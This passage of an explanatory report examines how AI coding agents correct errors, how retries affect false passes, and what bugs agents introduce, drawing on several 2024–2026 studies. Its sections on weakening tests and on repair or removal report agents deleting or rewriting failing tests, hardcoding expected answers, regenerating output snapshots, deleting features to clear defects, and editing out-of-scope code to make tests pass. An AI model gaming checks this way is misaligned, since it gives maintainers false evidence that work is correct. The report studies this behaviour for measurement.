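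## How do agents correct errors, and when does correction fail?

After an authorised request starts a run, the agent works unsupervised until it proposes a change. It can catch some of its own mistakes in that time. In the sales program, the agent corrected its filter after a test failed, but left the report heading wrong because no test covered it.

### The correction loop

An agent corrects its errors by editing the code, running a check, reading the result and editing again until it decides to stop. In Anthropic's example, Claude has to fix the failing tests for one file. On its first turn, it asks the harness to run the tests, and three fail. On its second, it reads the code and the tests. On its third, it edits the code and reruns the tests, and all three pass. On its fourth, it writes a short summary, and the harness ends the run because the response contains no tool request.

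The harness would therefore end the run the same way if the model wrote its summary while tests were still failing or before running any. Maintainers who want a firmer rule have to enforce it outside the model, for example with branch protection that blocks a merge until CI passes.

Copilot's agent runs more checks than this before it requests a review. According to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026), it runs the project's tests, the security scans and the project's linter, which looks for likely errors and style violations without running the code. It also requests comments from Copilot code review, a separate AI reviewer. GitHub says only that the agent will try to fix the problems these checks find. A project's administrators can turn off individual checks. In April 2026, GitHub began running the validation tools in parallel to save time, according to its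 *Copilot cloud agent’s validation tools are now 20% faster* (2026).

Agents get different information from different checks:

| Signal | What the agent learns | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler error | the file, the line and the rule of the language that the code breaks | whether code that compiles does the right thing |
| Failed test | an input, the expected result and the actual result | whether the code or the test is wrong |
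| CI result | how the change behaves on a clean machine, often with more tests than the agent ran | whether the change caused the failure or the machine did |
| Review comment | what a person noticed, which can include a design fault or a misunderstood request | which edit would satisfy the reviewer, and whether the same fault exists elsewhere |

A compiler error is the easiest signal to act on because it points to a place in the code. Python programs get less of this help because many such errors appear only when the faulty line runs. A review comment can be vague, but it is the only signal in the table that can reveal a problem nobody wrote a check for. Review comments also arrive late, and so do CI results on Copilot's changes when CI has to wait for approval. By then the agent's session has normally ended, and someone has to ask for another.

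This correction cycle depends on something failing. In *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when a code change makes a test obsolete without breaking it. They took 314 past changes from ten Java projects, removed the developers' updates to the tests, and asked agents to work out which tests needed changing and where new ones were needed. One change altered how jsoup, a library that reads and writes web pages, indents its output. Several tests failed, but another still passed because it stripped out line breaks before comparing the results and so could not detect the new formatting.

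Claude Code, Codex and an open-source agent called OpenCode had F1 scores between 45.7% and 49.4% at identifying the affected tests, whichever of the six models they used. F1 combines the share of affected tests that the agent found with the share of the tests it chose that were actually affected. For tests that still passed but no longer checked the updated behaviour, the average score was about 36%. Shang and colleagues traced the problem to the way the agents worked, which was to run the tests and repair whatever failed.

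### When the agent stops

Anthropic's software lets a project cap the number of turns in case the model does not stop by itself. In Anthropic's example, a cap of two turns would end the run before the edit. A cap of three would allow the edit and the successful test run, but the software would report an error because the model would have no turn left for its summary. Reaching the cap is therefore weak evidence of whether the code is right.

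A project can also cap spending. The software checks the cost against the cap only after each response, so a run can exceed the cap by the cost of one response, or more if the model has started other agents. Anthropic warns that without a cap, an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase" can run for a long time. GitHub's 59-minute limit on a Copilot session and the timeout in a Claude workflow also stop runs that go on too long.

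An agent can also lose instructions during a long run. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and every file it reads and every test result counts toward that limit. When the limit approaches, Anthropic's software replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, which may leave out instructions from the start of the session. An agent on its tenth attempt at the month filter might no longer have the maintainer's request to keep the change small. Anthropic advises projects to put lasting rules in `CLAUDE.md`, because the software includes that file in every request.

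### Why retries do not remove false passes

The agent's first finished change to the month filter was a false pass, meaning that it passed the available checks but was wrong. More attempts at a task make it more likely that some change will pass, but they do not make a passing change more likely to be right.

Suppose an agent keeps trying until an attempt passes the check, and the attempts are independent. Each attempt is correct and passes with probability *p*, is a false pass with probability *q*, and fails the check with probability *r* = 1 − *p* − *q*.

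The agent reaches attempt *i* only if the previous *i* − 1 attempts all failed, which has probability *r*^(*i*−1). The chance that the run ends there with a correct change is *r*^(*i*−1) × *p*, and the chance that it ends there with a wrong one is *r*^(*i*−1) × *q*. Adding these up over *k* attempts gives:

- correct change delivered: *p*/(*p* + *q*) × (1 − *r*^*k*)
- wrong change delivered: *q*/(*p* + *q*) × (1 − *r*^*k*)
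- any pass: 1 − *r*^*k*, which is 1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)^*k*

Dividing the wrong changes by all passes leaves *q*/(*p* + *q*), and *k* has disappeared. With *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.1, the figures are:

| Attempts allowed | Passes the check | Correct | Wrong | Wrong share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 10% | 25% |
| 2 | 64% | 48% | 16% | 25% |
| 3 | 78% | 59% | 20% | 25% |
| 5 | 92% | 69% | 23% | 25% |
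| 10 | 99% | 75% | 25% | 25% |

If a team gave such an agent 100 issues and allowed one attempt at each, the team would receive about 40 changes, 10 of them wrong. With five attempts at each, it would receive about 92 changes, 23 of them wrong, and all 92 would have passed the tests. In this model, extra attempts are worthwhile as long as a wrong change does less than *p*/*q* = 3 times as much harm as a correct one does good. If a wrong change does more harm than that, even the first attempt does more harm than good on average.

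The model also assumes that all tasks are equally hard, which makes its estimates too optimistic. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write solutions to short programming exercises, with at least 200 solutions per exercise on one of the benchmarks. They checked the solutions with each exercise's original tests, then ran a much larger hidden set of tests to find false passes, which are wrong solutions that the original tests accepted. Weaker models produced false passes at higher rates, and in many cases a weaker model could not have matched the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt even with unlimited attempts. When Stroebl and colleagues assigned a penalty to false passes, the best number of attempts was often below ten and could be zero for a weak model.

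They explain that tasks that need many attempts tend to be harder, and harder tasks produce more false passes. In an invented example, half of a team's issues are easy, with *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0, and the other half are hard, with *p* = 0 and *q* = 0.2. The averages are the same as before, so a quarter of the passes are wrong after one attempt. After five attempts, nearly all the easy issues have passed correctly, but about two thirds of the hard ones have passed wrongly, which raises the share of wrong passes to 40%. If a wrong change does as much harm as a correct one does good, the team should stop after two attempts.

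Attempts are not really independent, either, because an agent reads the failure message before it tries again. Suppose again that *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.1, but that the message raises the chance of a correct second attempt to 50%. After two attempts, 60% of issues end with a correct change and 16% with a wrong one, so the share of passing changes that are wrong falls from 25% to 21%. But an agent can also use the message to satisfy the check without solving the problem. If the second attempt has a 30% chance of being correct and a 30% chance of being a false pass, the share that are wrong rises to 37%.

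Even when feedback helps, the share of issues that end with a wrong change rises, in this case from 10% to 16%. A false pass ends the run without a failure message, so the agent learns nothing from it. Only a better check can reduce these errors. If a reviewer or an extra test caught half of the false passes and sent them back, *q* would fall to 0.05 and the share of passes that are wrong would fall to 14%, however many attempts the agent made.

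*Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated attempts, warns that tests can also reject correct code. When the attempts are independent, this only wastes time. But an agent that revises its code in response to the failure may replace correct code with code that passes the faulty test.

### Do agents weaken the tests?

The agent working on the sales program could also have got a passing test run by deleting the failed test or rewriting it to expect the midnight sale in April.

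*The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists several forms of this behaviour. An agent may change the tests, their expected outputs or their assertions (the lines that state what must be true). It may mark a test so that the test program skips it. It may leave the tests unchanged but write code that works only for the inputs they contain. In one of the paper's milder examples, an agent noted an instruction not to modify the tests, then added a new test file, which arguably broke the instruction but did not weaken the tests.

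Code that satisfies only the tests can cause problems much later. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes a change that fixed only the places the tests exercised, passed two rounds of work, and then broke later code.

There is little doubt that agents sometimes cheat by deleting or editing failing tests, or by writing the expected answers into the code. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) cites two 2025 benchmarks as evidence of this. Both were designed to measure such behaviour, so they are a poor guide to how often it happens in everyday work.

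In the best evidence on everyday work, pull requests involving agents were less likely to delete or modify existing tests. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,375 merged pull requests that showed signs of an agent with 95,759 that did not, all from 391 Java repositories between January 2025 and April 2026. It compared changes within the same repository and adjusted for their size. Depending on the kind of change, pull requests involving agents had 23% to 49% lower odds of deleting tests and 24% to 30% lower odds of modifying existing ones. Their odds of adding tests were at least 50% higher. When they did modify tests, they more often added assertions.

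These were merged pull requests, so reviewers may already have rejected the worst attempts. Agents modify fewer tests, which is not entirely good because some tests need to change when the code does. Shang and colleagues found that agents tend to overlook outdated tests that still pass.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) also found few deletions. Of 472 agent-written performance fixes that changed tests, only three removed any. But most of the test files that Codex changed already existed, and most of its edits regenerated stored copies of a program's expected output in a single project, mochilang/mochi. Regenerating such a file makes the test agree with whatever the program now prints. This is correct when the output was supposed to change, but otherwise it records a bug as the expected result, which a count of deleted tests would miss.

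Agents may also write tests that check too little. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 36% of agents' test commits added mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits. A mock is a stand-in for a real component, such as a fake database that always returns the same record. A test with a mock can pass even if the code would fail with the real component, though programmers often have good reasons to use one, particularly when the real database is unavailable.

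*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) checked more directly whether agents hide failures by editing tests. Four coding agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, as expected, since the tasks asked for new tests. They removed 101 assertion lines from existing test files and added no skip markers. The code never passed the agent's version of the tests while failing the project's original tests, so the removals did not hide any failure that the original tests would have caught.

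A project can do the same by running the old tests on the agent's new code. A failure shows a reviewer which test changes to check closely, but it does not prove that the agent cheated, because an intended change in behaviour can also break an old test.

### Correction from review comments at Google and Meta

A reviewer can catch a false pass, but the agent can correct the error only if it understands the reviewer's comment. The largest studies of this step measured Google's 2023 system and a similar one at Meta, called MetaMateCR, both of which were simpler than today's agents.

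Frömmgen and Kharatyan set the confidence threshold for Google's suggestions so that half of those in their evaluation data were correct. A stricter threshold would have produced fewer suggestions, while a looser one would have wasted more of developers' time and reduced their trust in the feature. At the chosen threshold, the system made a suggestion for about half of the relevant comments.

Developers previewed about 20% of Google's suggested edits in the beta version and about 40% after Google added a more prominent button. They applied 40% to 50% of the edits they previewed. Multiplying these rounded figures suggests that developers used the edits to resolve roughly 8% to 10% of relevant comments. That figure would understate the quality of the edits, since a developer could ignore a good suggestion. Many suggestions also conflicted with other changes the developer had made since the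 review.

*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes MetaMateCR, a tool at Meta that combined AI-written fixes with automatic checks. One language model judged whether a comment called for a code change, and another wrote a patch (a set of edits). Meta's systems then built the code and ran linters and tests on it. The developer saw the patch if it passed these checks or if the reviewer approved it.

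Meta tried GPT-4o first, then two versions of its own Llama model trained on engineers' responses to past comments. The larger training set had about 64,000 pairs of a comment and a patch. People labelled 18,000 of them, and a smaller model selected the rest. Before release, Meta tested the models on a separate benchmark of 206 pairs, counting how often a model's version of the file exactly matched the engineer's.

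| Model | Exact matches on the benchmark | Applied, as a share of comments judged to need a change | Applied, as a share of patches shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59% | 10.5% | 21.3% |
| Llama, small training set | 63% | 16.1% | 27.6% |
| Llama, large training set | 68% | 19.8% | 28.7% |

The 68% on the benchmark is far higher than the roughly 20% in daily use, even though exact matching counts a good patch as a miss if the model chose a different variable name. Meta's engineers had selected benchmark pairs with clear comments and accurate patches, and ordinary comments were probably harder. Better training seems to have helped in production, but Meta gave each Llama model to everyone, without a control group. The last increase in the share of shown patches that developers applied, from 27.6% to 28.7%, may be due to chance.

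Developers left more than 70% of the patches they saw unused, even though most had presumably passed the build, linters and tests. Passing these checks was therefore not enough to make a patch acceptable to them. Some of the unused patches may still have been correct, and Meta's tracking missed cases in which a developer reworked the code before using it. The figure also doesn't show whether the patches that developers applied were free of bugs.

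Meta also ran two randomised "safety trials" to find out whether showing GPT-4o's patches slowed reviews down compared with showing no AI patches. In the first, from 17 October to 21 November 2024, reviewers could see the patches and spent 6.7% longer looking at each change. The time that changes spent in review rose by 5.5%. Reviewers said they felt obliged to check the AI's patch as well as their colleague's code. In the second trial, Meta hid the patches from reviewers unless they chose to open them. It found no significant slowdown, and developers applied about as many patches as before.

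### Repair or removal

Wynter's own experiment, from November 2026, used current agents that could keep working on a problem. It covered 30 pull requests in copies of ten open-source projects. Each pull request added a small feature, and 25 of them contained a total of 31 planted defects. Some defects were visible in the code itself, such as a renamed function that other code still called by its old name. Most broke a rule specific to the project, such as a rule that data-handling code must not depend on code that handles web pages.

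Wynter tested Claude Code on each pull request with each of three models, Haiku 4.5 (the smallest), Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 (the largest). In some runs, the agent had to review the change on its own and fix any problems. In others, it received findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker that gave the location of a broken rule and the goal of the repair, but no patch. If findings remained after the first try, the agent could try once more. Wynter ran every combination five times, for a total of 125 runs per model and method on the defective pull requests.

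The shortest way to get rid of a defect in a new file is to delete the file. CodeAssure normally warns the agent after such a deletion, and Wynter repeated the experiment with the warning turned off. In the table, a defect counts as repaired only if the code compiled and kept its feature. "Removed" means that the agent got rid of the defect by deleting or emptying a file that the pull request added, or by undoing the renaming that the pull request was meant to make.

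| Model | Working alone | With findings, deletion warning off | With findings and deletion warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 26% repaired, 10% removed | 54% repaired, 15% removed | 69% repaired, 6% removed |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 46% repaired, 25% removed | 70% repaired, 23% removed | 90% repaired, 2% removed |
| Fable 5.1 | 45% repaired, 35% removed | 85% repaired, 14% removed | 93% repaired, none removed |

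Fable, the largest model, removed features most often when it worked alone. If the test had checked only that the defect was gone, Fable would have passed in 80% of runs instead of 45%. Removing a feature also removes its defects, so the agent had literally done what it was told, but a developer who wanted the feature would not consider the problem fixed.

The warning worked well against deleted files but did not cover every way of removing code. In 21 Python repairs, the agent kept the file but deleted the code that checked incoming data. This satisfied the rule about which parts of the program may depend on each other, without triggering the deletion warning. Wynter found these cases only by inspecting the changes afterwards.

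Another 50 apparent repairs, all in Rust or C++, did not compile. The agents had no compiler or test program in this experiment, so they could check their edits only by reading them. In normal use, compiler errors would have given them a chance to correct many of these mistakes.

Working alone, the agents repaired faults that were visible in the code in 14 or 15 of 15 runs per model, but repaired violations of a project's architectural rules in only 5 to 19 of 45. Wynter also gave Haiku and Sonnet comments from GitHub's Copilot code review, in its default setup without project-specific instructions, and found no significant change in either model's repair rate.

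The agents also often edited code that was already correct. On the five pull requests without defects, the agents working alone made unnecessary edits in 64% to 100% of runs, and Fable deleted the feature in another 20%. With Copilot's comments, Haiku and Sonnet each edited the code in 12 of 15 runs. With CodeAssure, which reported nothing to fix, the agents made no changes. The comparison is uneven because the agents working alone had instructions to find and fix problems, while the others only had to deal with reported findings.

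Wynter works for the company that makes CodeAssure. The company had configured the checker with each project's rules, including the types of rule that the planted defects broke, and the same team wrote the scoring program. The experiment is therefore good evidence that precise feedback helps an agent, but weaker evidence of how much CodeAssure would help a project whose rules are incomplete.

When feedback is incomplete, an agent can stop before it has fully fixed a defect. One pull request made an extra argument mandatory for a shared function but left four existing calls without it. CodeAssure reported only one of the four. In four of five runs, Haiku fixed that call and stopped, and the checker then reported no remaining problems. When Haiku worked without a list of reported problems, it repaired the defect in all five runs.

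## What kinds of bugs do agents add, and where?

When the agent first fixed the sales program's month filter, it also changed the dates in a report heading that nobody had asked it to touch. Agents can add bugs in several other ways. The table groups these bugs by how they arise and gives invented examples from the same program.

| Kind of fault | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | the agent breaks behaviour that the request did not mention | a fix to the filter changes the report heading |
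| Unverified assumption | the agent acts on a guess that it could have checked | the month ends at midnight UTC, but the shop keeps New York time |
| Missed requirement | the agent leaves out part of the request | the issue asks for a filter and a message for empty months, and the agent builds only the filter |
| Incomplete edit | the agent changes one place but not the others that depend on it | the agent renames `month_bounds`, and the report page still calls the old name |
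| Security weakness | the code works but lets someone misuse it | a search box passes a visitor's text to the database as part of a command |
| Poor maintainability | the code works but is hard to understand or change | three files contain copies of the same date calculation |

These kinds of bugs overlap. For example, an unverified assumption can cause a regression, so a study's totals depend partly on which label its researchers choose.

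### Twenty requests in a row

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested what happens when an agent keeps building on its own work. They built 280 chains of 20 requests each from parts of the histories of 140 open-source Python repositories. Each request asks for a change that the project's developers made. A language model wrote the request from the tests the developers added with that change, and the agent couldn't see those tests.

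Each request starts a new conversation, with the code as the agent left it after the previous request. The agent edits the code, runs any checks it chooses and submits. A separate program then runs the hidden tests for the new request and all earlier ones, except tests of behaviour that the developers later replaced. The agent is not told the result, and the next request follows even if the tests failed. To make sure that each chain of requests could be completed, Cuadron and Gupta kept only those in which the developers' own code passed every hidden test at every step.

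They tested ten models from Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT), Zhipu AI (GLM) and Moonshot AI (Kimi), all released in 2026:

| Model | Requests completed | Chains completed | Chains with no fault at any step | Regressions among first failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84% | 67% | 56% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81% | 62% | 51% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75% | 53% | 39% | 45% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 52% | 38% | 52% |
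| GLM-5.3 | 73% | 51% | 40% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74% | 51% | 41% | 39% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74% | 50% | 38% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72% | 45% | 33% | 46% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 44% | 34% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66% | 39% | 28% | 39% |

A chain counts as complete if the final code passes all its hidden tests, even if the agent broke something along the way and repaired it later. The first column understates how well the agents handled individual requests, because a request also counts as incomplete while a fault from an earlier one remains. New faults appeared in only 8.6% of requests.

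Even a low fault rate per request adds up over a chain of 20 requests. Opus 5.5 introduced a fault in about 2.8% of requests when its code was still free of faults. If that rate stays constant, the chance of finishing a chain without a fault is (1 − 0.028)^20, or 57%. For Opus 4.8, the rate was about 6%, which gives 29%. Both results are close to the measured shares in the table.

### Why the requests failed

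The ten models' first attempts led to a new failure on 4,787 requests. Cuadron and Gupta had GPT-5.6 Sol read each case, including the request, the agent's changes, the failed tests and the developers' solution, and choose among 17 labels. It attributed a third of the failures to the benchmark, for example because a hidden test required something the request had not stated. Claude Fable 5.1 then reran the code for the 1,733 failures that GPT-5.6 Sol had attributed to the benchmark or left unlabelled. It confirmed a fault in the benchmark in 795, attributed 743 to the agent and left 195 undecided.

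The last column of the table below adds those results to the original labels. A "first failure" is the first fault in a chain, before the agent had any broken code of its own to build on.

| Cause | First failures, original label | All failures, original label | All failures, after the second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 44% | 28% | 31% |
| Missed requirement | 11% | 14% | 18% |
| Wrong logic | 11% | 11% | 14% |
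| New code that the program does not reach | 5% | 7% | 11% |
| Other agent errors | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| Fault in the benchmark | 24% | 33% | 17% |
| No label | 2% | 3% | 4% |

So at least one failure in six was probably not the agent's fault. But the requests were rarely impossible. For 4,614 of the 4,787 failures, another model or another attempt passed the same request when it started from correct code.

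The labels are rough. No person checked them, and when two models labelled 275 failures from an earlier run, they chose the same label for only 55%. The figures for unverified assumptions are especially unreliable, because the paper's detailed breakdown includes them in "other agent errors", which make up 4% of failures, while one of its chart captions lists them at 19%.

The count of regressions is more reliable because it does not depend on a model's judgement. If a test passed before the agent's change and fails after it, the change broke something. By this measure, 44% of first failures were regressions, the same share as in the labels.

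### Breaking what already worked

By the labels, 37% to 55% of first failures were regressions, depending on the model. In 85% of the first failures that the tests identified as regressions, the agent broke a test from an earlier request in the same chain, typically one from three requests before. The agent had built the behaviour that test checked, in a conversation it could no longer read. In 39% of all first failures, the new request's tests passed and only older behaviour broke, so a project that tested only the new feature would have accepted the change.

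One example comes from lkml, a library that reads and writes files in a data-modelling language. The second request in a chain asked for a function that writes a block's name, a space and an opening brace. Claude Fable 5 wrote it correctly. The fourth request asked only for a function that writes lists, but the agent also changed the finished function, shown here in simplified form:

```diff
 def serialize_dict(name, contents):
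-    return name + " {" + contents + "}"
+    return name + ": {" + contents + "}"
```

The agent broke the format specified in the second request by adding a colon, which two old tests in the repository still required. It had noted that these tests were failing before it started and that the function was outside its task, but it changed the function anyway to make all the visible tests pass.

The benchmark's design was partly responsible. The real developers had updated those two tests, but agents could not see the update. Agents also had instructions not to modify tests, so the visible tests often did not cover the features an agent had just built. A project that merges a test with every feature would probably catch many of these regressions. When Cuadron and Gupta left the tests for earlier requests in the repository, success on the next request rose by 4 to 5 percentage points for the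 two models with reliable results. Some of that gain may have come from names and conventions that the tests revealed.

The count could also be too low, because the hidden tests cannot detect damage to behaviour that the developers never tested.

### Assumptions nobody checked

A second chain used cleo, a library for building command-line programs. Request 8 asked for Python decorators, which are lines beginning with `@` that a programmer places above a function. With GPT-5.6 Sol's code for that request, a single decorator was enough to turn a function into a command. In simplified form:

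```python
@app.argument("name")
def greet(name):
    print("Hello", name)
```

Request 9 asked that programmers be able to put several decorators on one function, with `@app.command` completing the registration. It did not mention functions that have only one decorator. The agent changed the code behind `@app.argument` roughly like this:

```diff
 def argument(name):
     def decorate(function):
-        app.add(Command(function, name))
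+        function.argument = name
         return function
     return decorate
```

The new version stores the argument, and `@app.command` later creates the command. `greet` has no `@app.command` line, so it is no longer a command, and two tests from request 8 fail.

The agent had looked for older behaviour it should keep. It found that the decorators came from the latest commit, which was its own, and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It could have checked this by running `greet` before and after the edit, but it tested only functions with several decorators, and those tests passed.

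The wording of request 9 makes this mistake easy to make, and four of the other nine models failed the same two tests. A programmer who had added the feature the day before would probably have remembered that one decorator was enough.

Agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests for their request almost as often as submissions overall (8.3% compared with 8.6%). An agent's tests tend to reflect its misunderstandings, as in the UTC example.

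### Missed requirements and incomplete edits

Suppose the shop owner asks for a page that lists one month's sales and shows "No sales" if there were none. An agent writes:

```python
def sales_page(sales, year, month):
    chosen = [s for s in sales if in_month(s, year, month)]
    return "\n".join(str(s) for s in chosen)
```

The list is right, but a month with no entries produces a blank page. The change breaks nothing that worked before, so the project's existing tests still pass. A reviewer has to compare the code with the request to notice what is missing.

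Missed requirements made up 8% of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures and 21% of Opus 4.8's, according to the original labels. The benchmark's requests were unusually thorough, with a median length of 493 words, so these shares may not apply to ordinary issues. An agent working from a two-sentence bug report has fewer stated requirements to miss but has to assume more.

Cuadron and Gupta have no separate label for incomplete edits. Their closest label covers new code that the program does not reach, for example because the agent connected it to one of two similar functions and the tests used the other. Such failures made up 4% of Opus 5.5's total and 11% of Opus 4.8's.

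A more familiar kind of incomplete edit renames a function but leaves its callers using the old name. Wynter planted defects of this kind in an experiment, so the experiment does not show how often agents make them.

### What static analysis finds in merged fixes

Linters and CodeQL are static analysis tools, which compare code with a list of rules without running it. They can find a call that passes two values to a function that needs three, or a function with so many nested conditions that people will struggle to follow it. But the rules don't describe what a particular program is meant to do, so these tools would miss the sales program's wrong dates.

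Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, applied a widely used tool, SonarQube, to 1,210 merged bug fixes that agents had written for Python projects. The fixes came from AIDev, so they mostly reflect the agents of mid-2025. Cynthia and colleagues analysed each project before and after the merge and counted the problems that were new:

| SonarQube's category | New problems | Most common |
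|---|---|---|
| Code smells (code that is hard to maintain) | 1,059 | repeated text, overly complex functions, unused parameters |
| Security hotspots (code that a person should check) | 83 | encryption, folders that anyone can write to, weak cryptography |
| Bugs | 48 | calls with the wrong number of values, loops over things that cannot be looped over |
| Vulnerabilities | 0 | |

SonarQube found new problems in 190 of the 1,210 fixes, or 16%. One pull request by Cursor's agent had 233 of the 1,190 problems. Larger changes tended to have more problems. After adjusting for the number of changed lines, Cynthia and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the agents.

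There were few bugs, but SonarQube rated 41 of the 48 as "blocker", its highest severity. It assigns that rating by rule, without running the program. The most common bug is still serious, because a Python call with the wrong number of values normally stops the program when it reaches that line. An agent can introduce this bug by changing a function without updating the code that uses it, or by making a wrong assumption about a function it never read. Claude Code's pull requests contained 16 of the 23 such calls, but the sample had only 15 pull requests from Claude Code, so one bad change could account for most of them.

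The code smells affect the next person who edits the program more than they affect its users. If the sales program has three copies of a date calculation, someone who later fixes a mistake in it may correct only two. Cynthia and colleagues did not examine bug fixes written by people, so we can't tell from their counts whether agents add more problems than programmers do.

### Security weaknesses

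It is unclear how often agents make software less secure. A security hotspot can be harmless. For example, weak cryptography is dangerous if it protects passwords but may be acceptable for checking whether two files match. A lack of reported vulnerabilities is also weak evidence of safety, since SonarQube reports only problems its rules cover.

*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* covers changes meant to improve security. Its researchers searched AIDev's curated subset for security terms, read the matches and confirmed 1,293 pull requests of this kind, about 4% of the subset. Of these, 554 added a security feature such as a login check, and 506 fixed a weakness. Most of the others changed security settings or updated outside libraries.

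Of the closed pull requests, maintainers merged 61.5% of the security-related ones and 77.3% of the others. The security-related ones took a median of 3.9 hours to close, and the others took about seven minutes. The researchers interpret this as a sign of closer scrutiny.

But much of the difference in merge rates comes from which agents did the work. Codex, whose work maintainers merge unusually often, wrote most of the non-security pull requests but only about a fifth of the security-related ones. By a rough calculation from the study's figures for each agent, the gap would shrink from 16 percentage points to about 4 if both groups had the same mix of agents. Claude Code was the exception, with a 15-point gap between its security-related pull requests (59% merged) and its others (74%).

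The researchers did not test whether the changes were secure. Merge rates don't measure how often agents add security weaknesses. A merged fix can leave a weakness open, and maintainers may reject a sound fix because they prefer another design.

### Where the risk is highest

The clearest danger is building on a mistake that nobody has noticed. Cuadron and Gupta gave three models the same requests twice, once on the developers' correct code and once on code in which the model had just failed a request without knowing it. They counted only failures of the new request's own tests:

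| Model | Failed on the developers' code | Failed after its own unnoticed mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13% | 22% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14% | 29% |
| Kimi K3 | 6% | 25% |

The difference for Fable 5 may be due to chance, but the other two are too large for that to be likely. When an agent's earlier code had passed the hidden tests, models built on it nearly as successfully as on the developers' code. The gap was less than 4 percentage points for every model, so AI authorship was not the main problem. Unnoticed mistakes also tended to remain. Only 27% of the tests that failed during a chain passed again later in it.

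Changing code that other features use is also risky if no visible test covers those features. Both the lkml and cleo regressions happened this way. The agent tested the behaviour it was working on but broke another feature that used the same code.

Some requests are much riskier than others. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain of requests, their first failures came at the same request 45% of the time, compared with about 5% if the positions had been unrelated. Faulty hidden tests probably explain some of that agreement, but a second agent may still fail at the same point as the first.

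There is little evidence about large commercial systems. The median repository in the BOBA benchmark had only about 420 lines of code at the start of its first chain, and both the benchmark and the SonarQube study covered only Python projects. More features can depend on the same function in a larger program, so an agent may have more chances to cause a regression. But larger projects may also have better tests, and compilers for other languages would catch some incomplete edits. The hidden tests and SonarQube's rules also provide little evidence about page layout faults, or about faults that appear only under heavy traffic or when several users change the same data at once.

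## Do agents' merged changes need more repair than people's?

People also merge regressions and half-finished features, so the faults described so far don't show that agents are worse. Three studies compared the two and got conflicting results. In popular projects in the first half of 2025, agents' merged pull requests were about 1.6 times as likely as people's to need a follow-up fix, a later change that repairs a fault they introduced. A census of public repositories found that developers undid Claude Code's commits less often than people's. In a sample of Python projects, later bug fixes traced back to agents' pull requests about as often as to people's, or slightly less often.

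The follow-up fixes are the strongest evidence, because the researchers checked whether each fix repaired the earlier change. They suggest that agents' changes needed more repair than people's, though the absolute gap is small, at about 13 more repaired changes per 1,000 merges. All three comparisons used data that ended in 2025, so the results may not hold for agents built on later models.

### Follow-up fixes

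Suppose the sales program's maintainer had merged the agent's fix without noticing the wrong report heading. Two days later a colleague spots it, and the project merges another pull request that restores `month_bounds`. Projects rarely record which earlier change a fix like this repairs, so researchers have to infer it.

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, did so for pull requests from AIDev repositories with at least 500 stars. For each merged pull request, they listed the fixes merged in the next 30 days that changed at least one of the same files, ignoring files that change in almost every pull request, such as changelogs. The list was still far too long, because a fix to an unrelated function in the same file would qualify.

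Takerngsaksiri and Duong then separately read 50 pairs of an agent's pull request and a possible fix. They used the titles, descriptions, commit messages and changes to the shared files to decide whether the later pull request fixed the specific change in the earlier one. They agreed on 45 of the 50. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, used the same information to label the other 4,716 pairs, including those for people's pull requests.

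To check the judge, Duong labelled 50 more pairs from each group. In each group, the judge had called 30 of them direct fixes, and Duong agreed with 27, so about one in ten of the judge's direct-fix labels was probably wrong. If the judge made this error equally often for agents and people, it inflated both rates but left their ratio unchanged. Thirty cases per group are too few to be sure that the error was equally common in both.

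For a fair comparison, both groups needed a full 30 days of follow-up before the data on people's pull requests ended on 28 June 2025:

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | 2,012 | 4,063 |
| With a possible fix | 20.9% | 14.7% |
| With a verified fix | 74 (3.68%) | 95 (2.34%) |
| With a verified fix, adjusted for the judge's errors | 3.34% | 2.10% |

Of the agents' 2,012 merged changes, 74 had a verified fix, compared with 95 of people's 4,063, a crude odds ratio of 1.59. That is 36.8 per 1,000 merges for agents and 23.4 for people, a difference of 13.4. Allowing for sampling error alone, the difference could be between about 4 and 23.

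Projects that use agents heavily might also fix code often, whoever wrote it, so Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents with people within each of the 218 repositories that had merged work from both, then combined the results. The odds ratio was 1.62, almost the same as the crude figure, so differences between projects do not explain the gap. The 95% interval runs from 1.10 to 2.39, so the difference could be slight or large.

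The result applies to fewer agents than the study's title suggests. The deadline excluded pull requests merged after late May 2025, which left four from Cursor and no verified fixes to Copilot's work. Claude Code had only two merges with a verified fix in the whole study. Nearly all of the 74 merges must therefore have come from Devin and Codex, and OpenAI had launched Codex as a cloud agent only in mid-May.

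In a wider group of 4,505 agent merges with no matching human group, 4.5% had a verified fix within 30 days. The rates were 5.5% for Codex, 3.7% for Devin and 3.5% for Copilot.

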